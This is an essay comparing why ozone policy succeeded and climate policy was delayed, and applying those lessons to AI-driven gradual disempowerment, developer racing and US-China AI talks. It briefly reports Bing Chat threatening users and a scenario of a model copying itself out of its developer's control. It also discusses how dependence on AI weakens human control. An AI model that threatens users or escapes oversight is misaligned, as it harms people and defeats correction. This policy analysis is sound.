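Greater scientific certainty does not explain the difference. When states signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The case for waiting was also much the same as it later was for the climate. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, argued in a position statement that new rules could wait because ozone loss would be gradual and research would soon settle the scientific questions. However, the public could grasp a hole in the sky and a risk of skin cancer more easily than the accumulation of CO2.

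As Smith (1998) notes, DuPont at first behaved much as oil companies did later, leading industry opposition to further controls and publicly denying that the evidence justified them. But between 1986 and 1988 it lobbied for a quick, binding agreement, and then for deeper cuts than negotiators had originally planned.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's support for a CFC treaty mainly to its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes that only DuPont and a few other firms could make. The ozone hole and the threat of new US rules added political pressure. A treaty also suited DuPont better than US rules alone because it would bind foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up more easily than Exxon could have given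 up oil.

Substitutes were only partly ready when DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont already had replacements for some foam packaging and for cleaning electronic circuits, but others still needed safety tests and new factories. The company warned that if these came too late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes how the treaty and DuPont's decision set off a race among small and large firms to find more substitutes.

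The cost of replacing CFCs therefore depended partly on policy, and also on the companies that made them. According to *Du Pont*, a case study by critics of the company, DuPont suspended its research into alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, because it no longer expected the government to act soon.

Free-riding was also less of a problem with ozone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the rich countries that emit the most greenhouse gas per person are unlikely to suffer the worst climate damage, whereas they had a strong interest in protecting themselves from ozone depletion. Rich countries still needed the agreement of poorer ones, which could otherwise have started making CFCs, but substitutes were cheap enough for rich countries to pay them not to. The treaty's ban on trade with non-members also made it costly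 to stay out.

| Possible cause of delay | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Warning in 1974; states agreed on cuts before scientists had explained the ozone hole | Call for cuts in 1988; emissions kept rising as scientists became more certain |
| Free-riding | Industrial countries gained even by acting alone; members could not trade CFCs with outsiders | Most countries lose by acting alone; no penalty for staying outside the treaties |
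| Incumbents | A few chemical companies, several of which could sell the substitutes | Coal, oil and gas companies, their workers, and states that live on oil revenue |
| Cost | A small part of the economy; substitutes available or likely | Most of the world's energy supply; alternatives expensive until the 2010s |

The two cases differ most on free-riding, incumbents and cost, and somewhat on recognition. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, might explain why one treaty worked and the other did not. Isolating the effect of incumbents would require a problem like ozone in every respect except that the incumbents could not sell the substitutes. The comparison does count against the idea that governments need complete scientific certainty before they act.

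Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the American position on both treaties by each treaty's expected costs and benefits to the United States. In a response, Daniel Magraw objected that this plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

A single decision can fit several explanations. Sunstein contrasts the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol with its 95–0 vote in 1997 against a treaty like Kyoto. That resolution opposed any agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. The first objection is about free-riding and the second is about cost, and industry groups were also campaigning against the treaty at the time.

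### The dispute over free-riding

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged the free-rider explanation in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). Using policy data, archives and interviews with officials, they argued that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty restrains free-riding. The European Union, for example, went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. In their view, conflict within each country over who pays decides climate policy, and free-riding adds little to the explanation.

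Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that this evidence cannot count against free-riding, because the standard models do not predict that countries will copy one another or that they will do nothing without a treaty. In a simple prisoner's dilemma like the 20-country example, a country loses the same amount by acting whatever the others do, so its policy should not respond to theirs. In Nordhaus's model, even a purely self-interested country sets some carbon price without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintained that evidence for free-riding is still missing.

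Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic. But their defence means the theory fits both action and inaction, so it needs some other prediction that could prove it wrong.

Country size provides one test of the free-rider explanation. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) models countries that differ only in population and consider only the damage to their own people. Each country then sets a carbon price proportional to its population. Allowing countries to form a coalition strengthens this effect, because at most two join and the largest is always one of them.

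Schmidt and colleagues looked for this pattern in the carbon prices of 195 countries, mostly for 2020, and did not find it. A country's price was about $0.22 per tonne lower for each additional percentage point of world population it had, a difference that could easily be chance. The result was similar without China and India, within Europe, and among the 40 countries that had a carbon price. Among those 40, controlling for income, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage did not change the result.

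A weak test can miss a real effect, but this one was precise enough to be informative. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage worldwide. The model then predicts that the price will rise by $2 for each percentage point of world population:

200 × 0.01 = 2

Judging from the reported significance level, the margin of error in the full sample was only about $0.60 either way, so the estimate clearly conflicts with the prediction. The prediction also implies that Sweden, with 0.13% of the world's people, would charge about 26 cents per tonne, but its carbon tax is well over $100.

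Carbon prices are only part of climate policy, though. China had spent heavily on solar power and batteries before it opened its national carbon market in 2021. Countries also don't always set their carbon prices independently, since most European Union members share one permit price for power plants and factories. The test is strong evidence against a model in which governments consider only their own country's climate damage, but it does not rule out that governments would do more if others could be made to contribute.

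Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, used the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 to study how countries respond to one another. Countries tended to pass more laws after others had passed more. In smaller samples of 40 and 50 countries, they also made their policies stricter after others had done so. Melnick suggests that governments learn from one another whether clean energy pays, and that this learning can outweigh the temptation to leave the work to others.

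American elections provide a sharper test. After Joe Biden won in November 2020, a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, when the average chance was about 12%. It should have fallen if countries treated one another's efforts as substitutes. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 made no clear difference. But Biden's election coincided with recovery spending after the pandemic and with a deadline for new pledges under the Paris Agreement. Melnick treats the correlations between countries as a check on an assumption, not as proof of cause, and they are consistent with every country doing too little.

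The Paris pledges are also weaker evidence of reciprocity than they seem. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the pledges with earlier forecasts of emissions. For each tonne that the United States originally promised to cut in 2030, other countries promised 3.9 tonnes. But the United States produces about an eighth of the world's greenhouse gases, so the ratio would have been about 7 if every country had promised the same percentage cut without regard to the others.

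Surveys suggest that voters do not insist on reciprocity. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found little support in the United States and 25 other countries for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries do the same. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) found, in experiments in ten major emitters, that foreign pledges raised public support for climate action only when they came without conditions. People close to the negotiations also seem to worry more about lobbies than about free-riders. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the climate convention and the IPCC ranked opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle and free-riding below most others. These are opinions, though, and negotiators may notice industry opposition more readily than a government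 that quietly does less.

### Whether action failed before industry organised

If climate policy failed before fossil fuel companies organised against it, their resistance cannot have been the original cause. Nathaniel Rich made this argument in *Losing Earth*, a 2018 article in the *New York Times Magazine*. He wrote that between 1979 and 1989 the science was clear enough, many Republicans favoured action, and industry had not yet begun its campaign of denial. His story ends in November 1989 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where ministers discussed freezing industrial countries' emissions. The United States, with support from Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, kept a binding target out of the declaration. Rich blamed human nature, particularly people's reluctance to make sacrifices for the distant future.

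Historians have found more resistance in that decade than Rich describes. Benjamin Franta traced misleading statements about climate science back to a 1980 book published by the American Petroleum Institute. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway had already described how a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the physicist William Nierenberg played down the need for action in its 1983 report. Nierenberg's defenders reply that the report reflected what the committee believed. Much of the resistance at Noordwijk came from the White House, where John Sununu, the chief of staff, distrusted the climate models and feared for economic growth.

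Rich is right that the large public campaigns came later. The Global Climate Coalition, the best-known industry group opposed to emissions limits, began only in 1989. But an industry does not have to campaign when governments already depend on it, so the lack of such campaigns in the previous decade is weak evidence that incumbents had no influence.

Human nature is a poor explanation for the delay on climate, because it was the same when governments acted on ozone. In the decade Rich describes, many of the same governments agreed to give up useful chemicals to prevent a harm that lay mostly in the future. People's impatience may have made climate policy harder, but something else must explain why governments acted on ozone and delayed on climate.

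The lost decade mattered a good deal. Stoddard and colleagues argue that moderate emissions cuts and a gradual move away from fossil fuels, starting in the late 1980s, could have prevented much of the climate change that is now unavoidable. Rich's evidence is most useful for showing that early action was politically as well as physically possible, even if cheap alternatives to fossil fuels did not yet exist.

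### Countries with the same science and the same treaties

Every government received the same IPCC reports, and most belonged to the same treaties, so neither can explain why some acted earlier than others.

*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) discusses how the United States supported limits on ozone-depleting chemicals early on but mostly opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant about ozone and active on climate. This reversal makes more sense if each country's position depended on what each treaty would cost its own industries. Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI, and by the 1990s it was already replacing coal with gas for other reasons. If Britain had simply been better informed or more willing to cooperate, it should have led on both issues.

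Britain and Germany make a closer comparison. Both were rich members of the European Union, had Kyoto targets and shared a carbon market until Britain left it at the end of 2020. Britain closed its last coal-fired power plant in 2024, while German law allows coal power until 2038. Coal mining had nearly disappeared from Britain after the government defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85, so few workers or towns were left to defend coal. Germany still had large mining districts, and it promised them up to €40 billion in the agreement to phase out coal. But the costs of replacing coal also differed, because Britain had North Sea gas and Germany was closing its nuclear plants at the same time.

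Comparing one country with itself over time removes more of these differences. Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012 and abolished it in July 2014, after a change of government. In those two years, the science and Australia's place in the world economy changed little, and other countries' policies did not change enough to explain the reversal. Domestic conflict over who pays is by far the simplest explanation. American climate policy has swung in the same way with each recent change of president.

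Larger samples give similar results but don't rule out other causes. Levi and colleagues, whose work Schmidt and colleagues summarise, compared more than 200 countries and regions. Good government and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of carbon prices, and heavy use of fossil fuels was the main barrier. The finding on public belief gives some support to the recognition view. Fossil fuel use could be a barrier either because it gives incumbents power or because it makes a carbon price expensive for everyone, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

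Texas shows the effect of cost more clearly. It has a powerful oil industry and politicians who mostly oppose climate policy, yet it generates more wind power than any other American state. Wind and solar power are cheap there, land is plentiful, and the state paid for transmission lines to carry the electricity to its cities. Wind power has grown despite the incumbents, but Texas still has no carbon price.

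### How the causes reinforce one another

The four causes are hard to separate partly because each makes the others worse. When clean energy is expensive, voters have good reason to side with a coal company against a carbon tax. If the company wins, demand for clean energy is lower, which keeps the price high for longer. Industry campaigns make the science seem less certain than it is. Opponents at home also point to countries that do nothing, and if their own government gives in, opponents in other countries can point to it too.

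The British Academy paper *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* links domestic resistance to free-riding. The costs of climate action fall first on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. Both responses make it harder for a government to act, which gives it more reason to leave the work to other countries. A state that appears to be pursuing its national interest may therefore be protecting a few industries.

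The evidence best supports the view that since the late 1980s, expensive alternatives to fossil fuels and domestic conflict over who pays have caused more of the delay than ignorance or free-riding. Cost best explains the rapid growth of emissions in Asia in the 2000s, and domestic conflict best explains why similar countries adopted such different policies. Slow recognition explains the delay well only before 1988. Free-riding probably lowered ambition everywhere and weakened the treaties, but the evidence may understate its effect because comparisons between countries hardly reveal a cause that affects them all.

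Making alternatives cheaper can weaken all the other obstacles. Once an alternative is cheap, a country gains by adopting it whatever other countries do, and new firms have an interest in defending it. A government also needs less certainty about the science to justify a cheap measure. This happened to some extent with CFC substitutes and later with solar power. Germany subsidised solar panels while its coal industry was still powerful and without waiting for a worldwide treaty, although much of the benefit went to other countries. Subsidising alternatives earlier would probably have been the most practical way to shorten the delay.

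## Which causes of delay recur for AI-driven disempowerment

Ignorance and free-riding delayed climate policy less than expensive alternatives and conflict over who should pay. In gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, competition between firms and states may matter more than it did for CO2. The harm may also be harder to recognize, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

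### Warnings without a measure

The 1965 warning about CO2 was an appendix to a report on ordinary pollution. By contrast, "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is devoted to the risk in its title, and it appeared before most of the loss of human influence it describes could have happened.

AI also has a rough counterpart to the IPCC in the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. It summarises research for governments without recommending policies, and it covers risks to jobs and human autonomy. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, it does not need line-by-line approval from governments, so it can be blunter, but governments can also disown its conclusions more easily.

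Voters are worried too. Two-thirds of respondents in an exit poll at the November 2026 US midterms said that AI will harm society more than it helps, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But the year's arguments had mostly been about data centres and AI-enabled hacking, and a voter can fear both without having thought about a gradual loss of influence.

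The kind of ignorance that explains inaction on CO2 before 1988 is therefore unlikely to recur. Measurement is a bigger problem. Keeling was measuring CO2 in the air by 1965, and the Charney panel could estimate its effect by 1979. For AI disempowerment, researchers have no agreed unit for human influence and no estimate of how much of it a given amount of automation removes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded their authority. Even for military systems alone, it calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

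The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment* reports that Kulveit and colleagues asked for measures of disempowerment in business, culture and politics. The obvious measures are misleading. Labour's share of national income would fall if AI replaced workers, but it also moves with trade, union strength and house prices. Figures on how many people use AI are easy to collect, but they do not separate use that empowers people from use that disempowers them, as the online forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all her code may have lost nothing important.

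The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), measures effects on individuals. It used a privacy-preserving tool to assess 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for those that could give users false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Some users, for example, asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them almost unchanged. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

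Users rated these conversations higher than average. If companies train their assistants on such ratings, they may encourage the behaviour that worries the researchers. Drivers also liked cheap petrol, but their preferences did not affect Keeling's CO2 measurements.

The study covers a narrower harm than gradual disempowerment. It examines single conversations, but a country's citizens could lose most of their economic influence without anyone having a harmful conversation. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describe that wider loss as more permanent and more structural. They also don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off in their sense.

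In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) come closer to measuring the wider loss. They recommend that organisations and governments track how many humans are in their decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree.

Suppose nine loan officers decide by majority vote, and their bank replaces them one at a time with AI systems. After the first replacement, the AI system already settles any case on which the eight people split evenly. After the fifth, the AI systems can outvote the remaining people. The human share of votes falls only from 56% to 44% at that step, so someone who watched only the share could miss the moment at which people lost control. Few organisations divide authority this clearly, and a manager who approves whatever the software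 recommends would still count as a human decision-maker. The human share could therefore also stay high long after people had stopped deciding anything.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes combining many observations into a single measure of how much power companies and other actors have over AI. *Tracking AI Influence*, a personal website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. Such collections could reveal a trend, but an index's score depends on the weights its designers choose, so two teams could get different scores from the same data, whereas two laboratories that measure CO2 in the same air will get nearly the same number.

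### Whether to wait for evidence

As long as the harm has no agreed measure, opponents of regulation can ask for more proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this demand can cause delay. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because a court might later see the documents. If legislators wait for evidence before they require disclosure, the evidence may never appear.

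Casper and colleagues also draw a parallel with tobacco. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without reasonably positive evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of denial, later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues place such statements beside a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which are about tobacco, climate or AI.

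The parallel shows that an industry can use calls for evidence as a tactic, but not that everyone who calls for evidence is doing so. It also relies on cases where the harm turned out to be real. A fair test would include cases where the feared harm never arrived and the people who asked for proof were right. Casper and colleagues do show a conflict of interest in one case: five of the seventeen researchers who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI businesses that the article did not list.

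The case for waiting is stronger for AI than it was for CO2. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI because there are no past cases to check a forecast against. In 1990, by contrast, the IPCC was certain that emissions would strengthen the greenhouse effect. The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

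A hasty law can also do harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. The paper also cites the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, rules are easy to impose but nobody knows which ones are needed, and by the time the risks are clearer, rules are much harder to impose.

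Casper and colleagues accept part of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Poor understanding of AI can justify postponing substantive rules, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information and impose little burden if the danger proves small. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States one each.

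This is a good answer to the general demand for proof, but it helps less with gradual disempowerment. Most of the fifteen measures require developers to document their own models. A government could know a great deal about every advanced model and still not know how many hospitals, courts and ministries had stopped making their own decisions. Only reports on how people use models after release would come close to showing this, and developers see only part of that use. A process rule suited to this harm would have to cover the organisations that adopt AI. It might require a public agency to record which decisions it has delegated and whether its staff could still make them.

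### Who would have to hold back

Climate treaties need nearly 200 governments to restrain billions of people who burn fuel. In AI, the number of actors to restrain depends on which activity has to stop. Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies decide which frontier (most advanced) AI systems to build, how quickly to build them, and when to release them. But gradual disempowerment also requires someone to replace people with those systems, and any employer or government office can do that.

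| | Burning fossil fuels | Building frontier AI | Replacing people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to hold back | Nearly all states, and the firms and households in them | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China | Employers, public agencies and armed forces everywhere |
| Gain from going ahead while others hold back | Cheaper energy | Customers, investment and perhaps a lasting lead | Lower costs and faster decisions |
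| How others can check | Fuel statistics and measurements of the air | Chips and data centres, but not easily what runs on them | No agreed measure |

An agreement on the pace of AI development should be easier to negotiate than a climate treaty because few companies are at the frontier, but rivalry gives each company a stronger reason to break it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that two developers can each race or slow down. Slowing down costs a developer 3 in lost income, and each developer that slows down reduces a shared risk, which is worth 2 to each of them. In one version of the example, a developer that races alone also takes customers worth 5 from its rival. Each developer's gains are measured compared with both racing.

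| | Nobody can take customers | The faster one takes customers worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 1 | 1 |
| Slows down alone | −1 | −6 |
| Races alone | 2 | 7 |

Both versions give each developer a reason to race, much as free-riding gives each country a reason to keep emitting. But the gain in customers raises the temptation to cheat on an agreement from 1 to 6. If the developers make this choice repeatedly, and cheating in one round leads both to race from then on, a developer that cheats gives up 1 in every later round. The agreement then holds if both expect it to last more than one further round without the gain in customers, or more than six with it. If cheating also goes unnoticed for two rounds, the six becomes twelve. Verification therefore matters more when the gain from moving first is large.

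Outsiders can verify part of what developers do. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of hardware and electricity, so a government could require companies to register any project that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy for danger for now, while accepting that computing power can be a poor one. A developer could stay under a threshold and still make a more capable system by improving its methods.

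Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes preparation for AI failures as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, but the burden falls on whoever slows down, limits a product or funds emergency capacity. Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, and argues that AI developers face the same problem. The comparison holds for uncertainty about where a threshold lies, but Mengesha extends it to uncertainty about the consequences, which made little difference to cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiments. Gradual disempowerment may not have a sharp threshold, in which case it would resemble ordinary warming more than the collapse of an ice sheet.

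Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. A government body would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Each company would know more about what its rivals intended, though registration would not force anyone to be cautious. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic has proposed allowing a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without them. This condition closely resembles those that European governments attached to their climate offers in the 1990s, except that it allows a company to do less, while the governments offered to do more.

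In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating worldwide, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This does not oblige either company to slow down, but evaluators inside both could make a later agreement on pace easier to check. Such an agreement might need government approval, since competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to produce less.

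Slowing the replacement of people by AI is in one way an easier problem than climate change. Most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes to the rest of the world, whereas a country that keeps people in charge of its courts, ministries and companies preserves influence mostly for its own citizens. A self-interested government therefore has a stronger reason to act alone, as rich countries had with ozone. But its firms might lose business to foreign competitors with lower costs, and its generals might fear an enemy that decides faster. The balance between these pressures and the local benefit will probably vary a great deal, for instance between a family court and an air defence system.

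### The US–China talks since September 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

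On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

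Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the new agreement is a television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

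The United States and China announced no major breakthrough when Trump and Xi met, and more tension over technology is likely before the January deadline of their trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

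Two governments can agree more easily than the nearly 200 members of the climate convention, who need a consensus. A joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014 helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement, so a bilateral dialogue on AI could lead to broader cooperation. Broader efforts on AI have been weak so far. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations count in which only seven states took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred or more took part in none. He also writes that the summit series that began in Britain in 2023 focused on safety at first, but by 2025 many participants compared it to a trade show.

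None of this deals directly with gradual disempowerment. A channel for reporting incidents is useful when an AI system attacks a power grid, but not when a ministry slowly stops making its own decisions, because there is no incident to report. Taking part in the use of force is one of the roles that give people influence over states, and the Shenzhen agreement does bear on it. Even there, governments are strongly tempted to make exceptions. Chesterman notes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons, which they might otherwise have condemned, because they sympathised with its cause.

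### Election spending on AI

AI companies are not yet incumbents in the ordinary sense. Society currently depends on human workers, so the incumbents include the lawyers, drivers, civil servants and programmers whom AI might replace. They have reason to resist the harm, whereas most incumbents in climate policy profited from it. Voters in 43 US cities chose to restrict data centres in 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. If opposition from established interests always delayed change, it might slow AI down.

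AI companies and their investors are nevertheless gaining political power quickly. In the 2026 midterm campaign they worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, financed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Its rival Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's report after the election.

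| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The success rates mean little, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. The two groups spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses Federal Election Commission records and puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That is about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries.

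Leading the Future's victory over Bores also hurt the group. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. By late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge this was a response to public hostility. Candidates whom investors supported openly could still lose. Two committees on the industry's side spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

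Individual donors gave much larger sums. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. The first figure alone is more than twice what Leading the Future spent, so much of the money probably served other purposes.

Despite these results, the industry may still have influence, because even an unpopular industry can do well if it only needs to stop laws from passing. A bill must get through the House of Representatives, the Senate and usually past the president, so its opponents need to win at only one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Lobbying probably also helped opponents of the Waxman-Markey climate bill, even though they spent less than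 its supporters.

### What company support for regulation shows

Some AI companies have asked for regulation more openly than oil companies usually did. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit group linked to Public First, on condition that the money does not pay for election campaigns.

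On a charitable reading, these companies differ from oil producers because their leaders believe the warnings and say so in public. Exxon publicly cast doubt on its own scientists' findings, whereas Amodei has warned about his own industry's product. He is also paying for a campaign that other AI investors oppose. The pressure from OpenAI's staff suggests that many people in the industry share his concern.

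A sceptic would say that companies support the rules that suit them. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory "even as they oppose any specific proposals in practice". Rules on testing and documentation cost a large developer little, particularly if it already does the work. Casper and colleagues defend such rules against the charge that they are too burdensome by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out risk assessments. A smaller competitor might find the same rules expensive.

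A call for national rules is also ambiguous in the United States. UA.News reports that the rival political groups disagree about whether a federal law should override the states' own AI laws. A weak federal law that cancelled stricter state laws would reduce regulation, but a company that backed it could truthfully say it had supported a national standard. Whether a company would accept stricter state laws on top of the federal one is therefore better evidence of its position than whether it favours regulation.

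Both readings can be true of the same company. DuPont supported limits on CFCs largely out of self-interest, but the limits worked. Self-interested motives would not make a good AI law less effective, though they matter for predicting which laws a company will support.

The prediction is discouraging for gradual disempowerment. A rule against models that help people make weapons removes a use that brings in little revenue, but a rule that kept people in jobs or decisions that AI could take over would reduce sales of the main product, as a limit on emissions reduces sales of oil. A company's support for the first kind of rule is therefore weak evidence that it would support the second. A company would give stronger evidence by backing a measure that would lose it customers, such as a requirement that courts or welfare offices keep human decision-makers. The charitable reading is plausible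 for sudden dangers, but it will remain largely untested for gradual disempowerment until a company backs such a measure.

### Dependence among users and governments

Even if AI companies never lobbied, other people would come to rely on them, as the Polish town of Bełchatów came to rely on coal. With AI, the dependent party may be the government that is supposed to regulate it. Sharma and colleagues mention evidence that members of Britain's House of Commons already use AI to help write their speeches. The members could easily go back to writing their own, but a tax authority that had dismissed the staff who understood its system would find it much harder to stop relying on AI.

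*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why legal authority and physical access to the off switch are not enough when an organisation has no other way to do an AI system's work. Turning the system off would disrupt hospitals, payments or transport, so officials would hesitate even without lobbying. The paper adds that organisations can avoid this if they keep independent backup systems, maintain human expertise and practise switching over. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a related danger for individuals, who may come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

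This source of delay is probably weaker for AI now than it was for climate in 1988. Most of the world's energy already came from fossil fuels then, whereas most offices could still manage without AI now. A government that acted soon would therefore face fewer voters and firms that depend on AI than one that acted later, which is the best argument for acting before the harm is measurable.

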